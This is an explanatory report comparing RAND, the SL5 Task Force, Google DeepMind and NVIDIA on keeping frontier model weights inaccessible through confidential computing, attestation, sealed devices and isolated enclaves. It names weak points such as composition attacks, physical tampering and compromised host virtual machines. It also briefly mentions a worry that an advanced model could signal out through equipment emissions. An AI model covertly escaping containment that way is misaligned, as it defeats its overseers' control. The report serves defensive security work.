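# Can AI model weights be made inaccessible to everyone, even people acting together, on current accelerators?

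## What the requirement says and the hardware it concerns

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, hundreds of billions or even trillions of them in the largest models. Anyone who copies them, and who knows or can work out the model's architecture, can run the model without the developer's involvement, monitoring or safeguards. Running a stolen model also costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, reports that training GPT-4 cost about $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Security experts have therefore proposed increasingly strict limits on who may access the weights of the most capable models, the strictest of which would allow access to nobody, including the people who trained them.

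That limit appears in version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, which Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in May 2024. The framework sets out five levels of protection for weights, numbered 0 to 4. At level 4 the weights are "generally not accessible to humans, even non-unilaterally". Non-unilateral access is access that several people obtain together, for example when two engineers approve a request that neither could approve alone. Most security rules deliberately allow such joint access, but level 4 rules it out.

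Google rated level 4 as approximately equal to level 5 on RAND's scale. For level 4, it named TPUs (Google's own AI chips) with confidential computing, a minimal trusted computing base, and dedicated pods, which are groups of linked chips reserved for high-value models. Confidential computing means processing data inside hardware that hides it from whoever runs the machine. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for that protection to hold.

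The lower levels leave far more people with access. Level 1 limits who can reach the raw weights and keeps models in development apart from those in production. Level 2, titled "Lockdown of unilateral access", only stops people outside the core research team from reaching the weights alone, and Google allowed exceptions for business need. At level 3, some developers still have unilateral access, but only through hardened workstations that log more of what they do. The scale then goes from letting trusted individuals act alone to denying access even to groups, with no level in between where every person needs a colleague's approval.

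The word "generally" in the sentence leaves room for exceptions, which Google did not define. Google described the framework as exploratory and did not tie level 4 to any particular model capability. It also based its comparison on an interim paper that RAND published in 2023, so the match with RAND's final levels is loose.

### RAND's five levels

RAND defined its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of the attacks a system can probably stop.

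| RAND's level | What a system at this level should stop | Google's nearest level (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs, and untargeted attacks by somewhat better hackers | None given |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals, of moderate effort or with no particular target | None given |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | 1, partly 2 |
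| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, which can mount over 100 a year | Partly 2, 3 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states, which mount only a handful | 4 |

RAND says systems at its first four security levels "can likely" stop their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. RAND is more cautious about SL5 because of the attacker such a system must stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary standard from a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force, describes this attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. The operation lasts for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind it.

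A definition of this kind leaves open whether the developer's own staff may read the weights. RAND's list of measures for SL5 allows the weights to be stored either in a sealed device from which no group of people can take them, or on an isolated network where approved people work on them directly. Only the sealed device meets the requirement in Google's sentence. The SL5 Task Force's standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, doesn't meet it either, because it allows access by joint approval. Operations on the weights require two authorised people, at least one of them with the highest of five staff clearances. An organisation could therefore reach SL5 under either document while a few of its employees, acting together, could still access the weights.

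In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proven technology is now enough to build SL5 facilities for one use, running trained models, if their operators accept fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access.

### Three rules that the wording can express

People who call weights inaccessible may have any of three rules in mind:

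- The one-person rule: no single person can obtain the weights.
- The one-organisation rule: no single organisation can obtain them, even if all its staff agree.
- The no-access rule: nobody can obtain them, alone or together. People can only use fixed functions, such as inference (running the model to get an answer).

Suppose a developer encrypts its weights and splits the key into halves. If two employees each hold one half, the system satisfies the one-person rule, but they can agree to combine the halves, or the chief executive can tell them to. If the developer holds one half and the company that runs the data centre holds the other, the system also satisfies the one-organisation rule. The two companies could still act together, and a court could perhaps order them to. Under the no-access rule, a chip generates the key internally and never releases it, so there are no halves to combine,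 and the chip performs only its fixed functions on the weights.

RAND's measures include the one-person rule for copying from SL3 upwards, so making a full copy of the weights requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. Google's level 4 is the no-access rule, qualified by the word "generally". *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes something close to that rule. For models that need SL4 or above, it says the owner may wish to keep the weights confidential from the start of training, so that even the owner cannot read them directly. Commercial confidential computing usually aims for less than the one-organisation rule. It keeps the weights from the data centre operator, but the developer can still read its own copy.

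### The parties

Four kinds of party have possible power over the weights. The developer trains the model, writes the program that runs it and normally controls the decryption keys. The data centre operator has the machines in its possession and controls the software that starts, stops and divides them up. The chip maker puts identity keys into its chips and signs their firmware, the built-in software on which every other protection depends. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who can modify an accelerator's firmware can disable its memory isolation, its encrypted data paths and its proofs of identity. (An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an NVIDIA GPU or a TPU.)

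The fourth party is the state, which may be able to compel the other three. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state stealing in secret. RAND adds that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have used state power for such operations on their own soil.

Google develops models, runs data centres and designs TPUs, so dividing power among these three roles at Google would not satisfy the one-organisation rule. A developer that rents NVIDIA GPUs from a cloud company is better placed to satisfy it, because three separate companies hold the three roles.

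Pattern Labs and Anthropic count the parties differently because they also want to protect customers' data. They list the model's owner, the service provider and the end user. The end user matters less here, because someone who only sends prompts uses the model without reading its weights.

The no-access rule must distinguish using the model from reading its weights, since a model that nobody could use would be easy to protect but worthless. Producing any answer requires arithmetic on the weights. There are methods for computing on encrypted numbers, the best known being homomorphic encryption, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for inference at this scale. The hardware must therefore hold the weights in readable form somewhere, and the developer has to restrict what comes out of it.

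Taking in text and returning text is a narrow function, but others are less safe than they look. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight on request. Each call reveals almost nothing, but a user who makes enough calls can copy the whole model. Some legitimate work also needs broad access. Much of the popular software for debugging models or studying their internals gives users the full weights, so a strict no-access rule would exclude it.

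### The path of the weights through a machine

NVIDIA's GPUs are the best-documented case. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with its Hopper generation; earlier versions of the technology covered only the host processor, the general-purpose chip that runs a server's operating system. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the route that data takes on Hopper and its successor, Blackwell. The table shows where weights are unencrypted on that route.

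| Place | Ordinary machine | Machine in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted, as a rule | Encrypted |
| Host memory | Unencrypted | Encrypted by the host processor |
| Host processor cores | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, inside a protected area |
| Link from host to GPU | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, behind access controls |
| GPU compute cores | Unencrypted | Unencrypted, behind access controls |
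| Links between GPUs | Unencrypted | Unencrypted in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, encrypted on Blackwell |

The weights start as an encrypted file, which can sit in ordinary cloud storage because it is useless without its key. The key belongs somewhere safer, such as a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret on request and is built never to reveal it. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most important signing keys in HSMs. RAND's sealed device for SL5 applies the same principle to the weights themselves. This is a far larger job, because an ordinary HSM stores a short key and performs a few simple operations with it, while RAND's device would hold a whole model and run it.

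None of this protects a copy kept elsewhere. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is becoming less common.

On an ordinary machine, the host processor decrypts the file into its own memory and passes the weights to the GPU. Anyone who controls the operating system can read them on the way, as can anyone who controls the hypervisor, the software a cloud company uses to divide one machine among several customers. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. It is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Intel and AMD sell server processors that can turn an entire virtual machine into a TEE, with encrypted memory that the hypervisor cannot decrypt.

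The service that holds the key must be sure it is dealing with a genuine TEE that runs the right program. This is the purpose of attestation, a signed statement by hardware of what it is and what software it is running. Attestation depends on a root of trust, meaning a key and some circuitry that the manufacturer builds into the chip. NVIDIA fuses such a key onto each GPU, and the GPU runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out the exchange roughly as follows:

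1. While the machine starts up, the hardware computes a fingerprint (a hash) of each piece of software that loads.
2. The program inside the TEE creates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a document that contains the fingerprints and the public key.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved program.
4. If they match, the service encrypts the key to the weights with the public key and sends it over. Only the program inside the TEE has the private key that can open the message.

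Attestation identifies a program but does not check what the program does. A program that printed out all the weights would pass if its fingerprint were on the approved list, so people have to audit the code beforehand. The exchange also does not prevent the owner of the key service from changing the list.

The weights must then move from the host to the GPU. When the machine starts, the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU establish a secret session key. The host encrypts the weights with this key and places them in a "bounce buffer", shared memory whose contents other software on the machine can see but not decrypt. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered or replayed it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory. On Blackwell, with a suitable host processor, the link can do the encryption, so the machine no longer needs the bounce buffer.

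The GPU's memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the compute cores. While the model runs, the weights are unencrypted in both the memory and the cores. The GPU protects them by restricting access. It blocks the host from reading the protected region of memory, and in confidential mode it also disables the debugging ports and performance counters through which information might leak.

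Speed is a large part of the difficulty, because encryption between memory and cores would have to keep up with the memory's bandwidth. Each Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 GB of HBM, according to *Secure AI*, a product description from the server maker Supermicro. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives the memory's bandwidth as about 8 TB per second, and about 22 TB per second for NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation. At 8 TB per second, a GPU can read its entire memory about 28 times a second.

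Some models are too large for one chip, so the requirement also concerns the links between chips. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models already took up 1 TB or more. A 1 TB model needs at least four Blackwell Ultra GPUs, not counting working data, and the chips must constantly exchange results as they compute. During inference the links carry mostly intermediate results, but in training, where many chips often share a single copy of the weights, the weights themselves may cross the links repeatedly.

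On Hopper, eight GPUs can work together in confidential mode, but the traffic on NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts this traffic for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, as a single security domain that includes the links.

Data leaving the GPU takes the same route in reverse. The GPU encrypts all of it, including answers to prompts and, after training, new weights on their way to storage. The hardware destroys the session keys when the operator shuts down the virtual machine or resets the GPU.

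The trusted computing base includes the host processor, the operating system and driver inside the virtual machine, the GPU with its firmware, the program that runs the model, and the service that releases the key. Designers disagree on how much of this an accelerator needs, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that there is still no standard criterion for building an accelerator TEE.

Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to control who can read its memory. They note that on Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification still depend on the host processor's TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights. The host then forwards encrypted data it cannot read, and its software no longer needs its own TEE.

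## The view that new hardware has to be built first

The weights are unencrypted inside the accelerator, so anyone who controls the chip, or opens it with the right tools, can bypass all the encryption around it. A developer can rewrite its software at any time but cannot add a missing circuit to a finished chip. If the chips on sale lack the necessary protection, somebody has to design new ones, which takes years.

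RAND concluded in 2024 that existing hardware fell short, and Thiergart and colleagues reached the same conclusion for the SL5 Task Force in March 2026, but the two groups disagree about the remedy. RAND's strongest proposal is a sealed device that holds the weights and never releases them to anyone. The Task Force wants better accelerators inside an isolated and closely guarded network, where a few cleared people acting together could still reach the weights.

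### What RAND found missing in 2024

RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe that products then on the market could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, so several measures on its SL5 list still needed to be developed. It deliberately left out measures that needed new scientific research or might be impossible. RAND therefore treated SL5 as an engineering job, though one that would probably need help from national security agencies.

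The shortfall started one level lower. RAND's measures for SL4 include confidential computing, on three conditions:

- The TEE must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
- The TEE must run only signed programs that auditors have checked and that return nothing except the model's answers.

The GPUs of 2024 did not meet the first condition, because their confidential computing did not protect against physical attacks. RAND also wanted auditors to examine the source code behind the hardware, and it said the gap was particularly large for GPUs and network cards.

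These judgements rest on interviews with 32 experts, including six government security officials and 14 people from frontier AI companies. Nobody tried to build or attack an SL5 system. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although RAND considered it not yet ready for production. The experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought RAND's SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

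The conclusion is also more than two years old, and RAND's 2026 report on inference data centres is more optimistic. Whether an SL5 facility also shuts out the developer's own staff depends on which of two storage options the developer chooses.

### An isolated network or a sealed device

At SL5, RAND requires every copy of the weights to be kept in one of two environments. Option A is a completely isolated network, connected to the outside only for uses essential to production. Inside it, approved people can train models, run experiments and study a model's internals with few technical restrictions.

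Data should rarely leave this network, and only after several people have reviewed and approved the transfer. It should be encrypted and carried on media that are easy to destroy and can hold at most 1% of the full weights. RAND suggests optical discs. For a 1 TB model the limit would be 10 GB, so a DVD (4.7 GB) would qualify but an ordinary Blu-ray disc (25 GB) would not. Total outgoing data may not exceed 50 GB a month, so a 1 TB model would take at least 20 months to leave.

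Option A still leaves many people with access to the weights. From SL3 upward, RAND's rules allow up to 50 people direct access on an isolated network, and up to 20 people to make copies. At SL5, none of them may work alone. This stops a single thief, but it relies on colleagues to watch and refuse one another, so enough of them acting together can still read the weights.

Option B replaces the room full of trusted people with a device. RAND describes it as a variant of the HSM, built for machine learning, and gives it these properties:

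- It holds the weights themselves, where an ordinary design would hold only the key that decrypts them.
- It performs inference and a limited form of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and has no function that outputs the weights.
- Its hardware enforces these limits, so they do not depend only on a check that the software carries a valid signature.
- A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds it, and the whole device stands in a facility that already meets the SL4 rules.

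The third property separates the device from a well-run confidential computing service. If only signed software enforced the limits, whoever controlled the signing key could sign a new program that released the weights. No signature can lift limits that are built into the circuitry, so even if the developer's entire staff agreed to extract the weights, the device would still allow only inference and limited fine-tuning. This is why option B meets the no-access rule and option A does not.

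Even so, the rule only takes effect once the weights are in the device. RAND accepts that the initial training of a model may be infeasible inside such hardware. In that case, the developer trains the model in the isolated network, loads the finished weights into the device there, and takes the device out. No other storage device holding the weights may leave. The people who trained the model could access the weights until they were loaded, and RAND does not require anyone to destroy the copy that stays behind. To satisfy the no-access rule completely, a developer would have to train inside sealed devices from the start, or destroy every other copy and find a way to prove it.

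### Why RAND looks to root certificate keys

RAND took the idea from certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites. Browsers trust an authority because they trust its root key, so a thief who obtained that key could impersonate practically any website. The authority needs the key for signing and can't simply lock it away, so it relies on an HSM to guard the key while it is in use.

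Model weights pose the same problem, and RAND considers option B far more robust than the other approaches in its report. The device exposes much less to attackers and is better protected against physical attack. It also seems less vulnerable to the mistakes that undo many security systems, such as a wrong setting or a policy that nobody carried out, whereas option A requires 50 people to follow the rules every day.

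The comparison with root keys has limits. A 4,096-bit root key takes up 512 bytes, so a 1 TB model is about two billion times larger. Authorities rarely use their root keys and usually keep them offline, while a popular model has to answer requests around the clock. Cryptographers design signatures so that even a large collection of them reveals nothing useful about the key. Nobody has shown the same for a model's answers, and RAND acknowledges that the device does not protect against abuse of the functions it permits.

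### What RAND left for others to design

RAND knew of no existing implementation of option B. It listed questions a designer would have to answer, most of which involve a trade-off between security and usefulness.

The hardware's designers would have to decide how much flexibility to allow. Developers keep changing model architectures and the loss function, the formula that scores a model's output during training, so a device built for a single architecture might be obsolete within a year or two. But if the device accepted any architecture, someone could extract the weights by specifying a "model" that only passes them to the output.

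Copying the weights onto new devices is also awkward. RAND expects all production models to run on these devices, including models that serve the public or run on a customer's premises, so a successful model would need many of them. Letting devices send the weights to each other would allow the developer to expand quickly, but it would also give attackers a channel worth attacking. Without such transfers, staff would have to load each device separately inside the isolated network.

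When many chips train one model, they must constantly synchronize their copies of the weights. RAND did not settle whether sealed devices should be able to do this, or how to prevent users from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers or from the gradients, the corrections that training computes for each weight.

The required strength of the enclosure is unclear too. RAND asks for "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, has only four levels, so no laboratory can certify a device to level 6. Level 4 requires an enclosure that detects penetration from any direction and a module that erases its secrets in response. RAND may have wanted something stronger, or it may have made a mistake. RAND adds that conforming to the standard might not be enough, and recommends asking the national security agencies for specific guidance.

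### The Task Force's isolated network

The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025 and has written a far more detailed specification. Its technical work involves about 100 people, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and staff from data centre companies. In the specification, Thiergart and colleagues thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), but note that these people do not necessarily endorse all of it. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings, chips and staff vetting.

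Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research. They expect such a developer to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. Their design can therefore give up public access to the models, which RAND wanted to preserve. Their SL5 Network supports development, training and internal use. The whole network is air-gapped, meaning that it has no connection to the internet or any other external network.

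The network may extend over several sites, including offices in a city. Each site must follow rules based on those for rooms where US agencies handle secret intelligence, with double doors that admit one person at a time, radio shielding and no wireless devices. Traffic between sites passes through two successive encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

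Most of the developer's researchers would work in this outer network without direct access to the weights. The weights are kept in Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated areas for systems that need direct access for training, inference, fine-tuning or research into a model's internals. Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so copying the weights out would take too long to be practical.

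Researchers may not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They prepare a program outside, and it runs on the weights only after others have tested it and an authorised person has signed it. Experiments that the AI models devise run outside the enclaves, on confined machines. Racks that process the protected models need their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues worry that spies could pick up emissions from the equipment and that an advanced model might learn to send signals by varying them.

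These rules would make research harder. A developer that trains one model across several distant data centres sends large amounts of data between them, and the standard requires anything above the enclave's cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that such training may be infeasible. They speculate about training in which the sites exchange updates once a day by courier.

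This is similar in structure to RAND's option A and also allows joint access, but it controls more tightly what people can do inside. The standard's requirements for the chip bring it closer to option B.

### Five requirements for the accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues set five requirements for an accelerator that would protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host machine, taps the cables between chips, or physically attacks the hardware.

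Each accelerator needs a root of trust. Its manufacturer must build in an identity key, and the accelerator must support attestation. A separate secure component inside the accelerator stores this key and others where the host cannot reach them. Before two accelerators exchange data, they check each other's attestations directly, so a compromised host cannot connect either one to an impostor.

With **device-controlled memory isolation**, the accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host may read, and the host cannot overrule it, even with the highest privileges on the machine. The accelerator has to withdraw the host's access before it decrypts incoming data, and finish encrypting its results before it restores that access. Otherwise, the host could briefly read the weights.

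**Link encryption.** Accelerators must encrypt everything they send one another over links such as NVLink. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as an addition to encrypting data on its way into and out of the accelerator. Both are needed because link encryption only stops someone who taps the cable, and the other encryption only stops someone who has taken over the host.

**Tamper protection.** Makers of secure hardware often protect only the small component that holds the keys. Thiergart and colleagues extend the protection to every place where data is unencrypted, including the compute cores and the accelerator's memory. The chip should detect an attempt to open or alter it, and it may respond by erasing what it holds. They leave the exact mechanisms to each organisation. Protection also has to start during design and manufacture, because a back door added at the factory could defeat all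 the other measures.

**Execution integrity.** An accelerator in an enclave accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer and checks signatures on all other code, including the small programs that each carry out one step of a computation. Signatures alone do not prevent a composition attack, in which someone extracts the weights by running approved steps in an unapproved order. To prevent this, either the firmware should enforce the order or the developer should merge the steps into larger programs and verify each one as a whole.

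An accelerator with all five features would do much of what RAND wanted from its sealed device. But RAND's device can perform only the functions that its hardware allows, while the Task Force's accelerator runs any program with the right signature, including programs for training and for research into the weights. A group with the authority to test, approve and sign programs could therefore approve one that releases the weights. This flexibility also makes the accelerator far more useful, because researchers can keep changing how they train and study their models.

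### How far Blackwell falls short

NVIDIA's Blackwell is the only commercial accelerator that Thiergart and colleagues assess by name. They find three gaps:

- As noted earlier, memory isolation and code verification depend on the host processor's TEE.
- NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from the threats its confidential computing is meant to stop.
- Blackwell, like other current products, has no mechanism against composition attacks.

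Blackwell has a root of trust and can encrypt its links, as described above, so it at least partly meets two of the five requirements. It is weakest on tamper protection, because it was not designed with physical attackers in mind and buyers therefore have no basis for relying on it against them.

Some of these gaps are easier to close than others. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, already removes the host processor from the trusted computing base and has the firmware check the order of operations. Thiergart and colleagues regard it as promising, and also note that a developer could merge and verify its programs without help from the chip maker, though this would make the software more complicated. Detecting intrusion into a chip's cores and memory requires new hardware, because no update can add the sensors. The case for new hardware is therefore strongest for physical attacks and weakest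 for composition attacks.

Thiergart and colleagues show that one leading product falls short, but they do not survey the market. They do not discuss Google's TPUs or Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

### The target of 2028 or 2029

The Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It chose these years because of what it expects AI to do by then. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's forecast that it will have automated researchers by 2028. They also cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor. If Amodei is right, developers could need SL5 in 2027, before either target year.

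The target leaves little time to develop chips. Designers must include security features before tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues say such features take years to develop. They urge developers to approach chip makers while the architecture can still change, to write the five requirements into purchase contracts, and to test a sample of the chips on delivery. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that the chip's proofs of identity are valid, and that it rejects unsigned firmware. Google designs its own accelerators, so it could set such requirements internally. Other developers have to persuade a supplier whose other customers may not want to pay for the security features.

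Thiergart and colleagues themselves doubt that this will work in time. They list as open questions whether accelerators that meet the requirements will be available when developers need them, and whether controls on the order of operations are feasible for developers' actual work, such as training and research into a model's internals. They updated the standard on 4 June 2026 and kept the same target. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*, part of the updated text, still includes both doubts, and the assessment of Blackwell in the Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* has not changed.

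The people behind the project have acknowledged the delay from the start. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the effort was "probably about three years late" but still worth making, and she was unsure whether a developer at SL5 could continue to run inference. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the Task Force, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the present course, SL5 will probably not exist before AI can automate AI research.

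If the chips are late, a developer could still build the network, the shielded rooms and the capped connections around ordinary accelerators. That would keep most outsiders away from the hardware. It would do much less to stop insiders who are allowed into the rooms, which the strictest reading requires.

### Nevo's proposal for a national sprint

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, believes that companies will not build this hardware unless the government pushes them. Nevo's 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* gives two reasons. A company bears only part of the damage if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model, so it spends less on security than the public would want. And a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not.

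Nevo cites the developers' own plans as evidence. For models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, Google DeepMind planned security at SL2, which is not designed to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures for comparable models. DeepMind had described its strictest level, level 4, only a year earlier, and by this account its plans were far below that level.

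The sprint would begin with research. Nevo wants the US National Science Foundation and DARPA to fund accelerators and whole clusters that resist physical attack, and confidential computing suited to AI. The work should continue at least until the technology works in a realistic environment. The government also has its own anti-tamper technology, some of which it has kept from industry because it is sensitive. Nevo suggests licensing or releasing it, which could save chip makers some development time. Nevo also suggests setting up sites where specialists try to break into AI hardware.

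Buildings would follow in two stages. First, the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would set up small pilot sites that run trained models but do not train large ones. These sites would test the technology and host sensitive government work. In an emergency, they could also house a model that its developer discovered, after training, was too dangerous to leave where it was. Full-scale facilities would come later, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Every three months, US intelligence and military hackers would attack the country's important AI systems, using insider credentials and physical break-ins as well as software flaws.

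Starting with inference also makes sense for a sealed device, because RAND's option B covers only inference and limited fine-tuning. A pilot site would be a natural place to try the first sealed devices. Government ownership has a drawback, however, for anyone who wants the weights to be inaccessible to every party. The state can already compel the other parties by law, and if it also owned the machines, it would have more power over weights on ordinary accelerators than it has now. Only hardware that its owner cannot open would avoid this, and Nevo does not require such hardware.

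Others have made similar calls for public money and direction. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends government funding for neglected research, including work on hardening AI chips against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as power use or timing. It also wants a security standard for data centres that starts with current best practice and becomes stricter in phases. On 30 November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher were still urging Washington, in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, to treat the security of AI developers as its own responsibility.

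### The requirements compared

The table compares RAND's SL5 measures, the Task Force's standard and level 4 of Google DeepMind's 2024 framework. "Not specified" means the framework's short description of level 4 does not cover the point.

| Requirement | RAND (2024) | SL5 Task Force (2026) | Google DeepMind (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights | Option A: approved people, never alone. Option B: nobody | Two authorised people together | Generally nobody |
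| Where the weights sit | Option A: isolated network. Option B: sealed device | Weight Enclaves inside an air-gapped network | Dedicated pods of TPUs |
| Work allowed on the weights | Option A: training and research. Option B: inference and limited fine-tuning | Training, inference, fine-tuning and research, by signed programs only | Not specified |
| Service to the public | Yes, through option B | No | Not specified |
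| Control over the chip's memory | Option B: no function can output the weights | The accelerator controls access, and the host cannot overrule it | Confidential computing with a minimal trusted computing base |
| Encrypted links between chips | Left open for option B | Required | Not specified |
| Protection against tampering | Option B: tamper-proof enclosure, to a level that does not exist | Compute cores, memory and keys, by mechanisms each organisation chooses | Not specified |
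| What enforces the limits on programs | Option B: hardware, in addition to signatures | Signatures, plus checks on the order or combination of operations | Not specified |
| Target date | None; "currently not possible" in 2024 | 2028 or 2029 | None |

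## The view that accelerators on sale already supply most of the protection

RAND and the SL5 Task Force both ask for hardware that they did not find on the market. Companies that make accelerators or sell confidential inference on them focus more on what customers can already buy. NVIDIA tells customers that AI security is "possible today", wherever their machines are. It says its GPUs protect weights, prompts and training data during use, at up to 98% of normal speed, and that many programs need no changes.

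The argument is strongest for attacks through software. Confidential computing, which developers can already use, removes the cloud company's administrators and hypervisor from the trusted computing base. The dispute is mostly about people who can open the chip, defeat the host processor's TEE or misuse an approved program.

Some developers already rely on the technology to protect their weights. NVIDIA's examples include Dell and SpaceXAI, which use it on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' own premises, and the speech company Deepgram, which does the same for its voice models. These developers give their encrypted weights to the customers they want to keep from reading them. The examples are a seller's success stories, not security tests, but they show that some companies are willing to risk their weights on the technology.

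NVIDIA's record of improvement also supports its case. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) recounts how outside researchers tried for years to add a TEE to GPUs. The designers of Graviton, a 2018 proposal, wanted to modify the part of the GPU that receives commands, but NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary, so they could only evaluate the idea in emulation. NVIDIA could change its own chips, and it added a TEE with Hopper. Blackwell then encrypted links that Hopper had left unencrypted. If this continues, ordinary product upgrades may give developers much of what the Task Force wants.

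### From power-on to the first computation

Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed the process on an H100, a GPU of the Hopper generation. Together with the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, their account fills in the route outlined earlier:

1. The cloud company sets the GPU to confidential mode, which takes effect at the next reset. The host processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that contains a whole operating system, and assigns the GPU to it.
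2. The GPU starts. A small security processor on the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before the GPU's control processor may run it. Nobody can then modify the firmware until the next reset.
3. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory. One firewall blocks the host from this region and from most of the GPU's control registers. Another blocks GPUs connected over NVLink.
4. The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU's control processor agree on a secret by a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method that works even when others can read every message. They derive separate session keys from it for commands and for data.
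5. The GPU signs an attestation report. The signing key derives from the chip's built-in identity key, which only one security processor can reach. A verification service compares the report with the values it expects.
6. If the report and the host processor's own attestation both pass, a key service sends the key for the weights to the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU's protected region, encrypted with a session key on the way.
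8. The GPU runs the model. Afterwards, the software clears the GPU's state before the virtual machine shuts down.

The virtual machine needs the attestation before it trusts the GPU with anything, because a Diffie-Hellman exchange by itself does not reveal who is at the other end. NVIDIA's software allows programs to run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. NVIDIA's reference design for protected containers (packaged programs that share a machine) likewise keeps the model encrypted until a "key broker" has checked the attestation.

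The encrypted transfer uses AES-GCM, a standard method that hides a message and reveals any change to it. AES-GCM encrypts each message using the 256-bit session key and a 96-bit number that must never repeat under the same key. Both sides generate this number by counting upwards, and the receiver uses its own count instead of the sender's. If an attacker records a valid message and resends it, the counts no longer match and decryption fails.

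The numbers run out after 2^96 − 1 messages, when the software must replace the key. At a billion messages a second, that would take about 2.5 trillion years. Replacing keys sooner limits how much data a stolen key exposes, and Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the replacement as automatic. But according to NVIDIA's release notes for its 580 series of drivers, Blackwell's single-GPU mode did not yet support it, so buyers have to check the software version as well as the chip.

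Most servers also contain a small management computer that lets technicians inspect, update and restart the machine remotely. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks every path from this computer to customer data and reports only basic information about its own health. NVIDIA also offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. A service that holds the decryption keys for valuable weights should not release those keys to a GPU in that mode.

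The virtual machine is the most exposed part of the sequence. It holds the readable weights before the GPU does, and it has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's and AMD's host TEEs, which the companies had to fix with updates.

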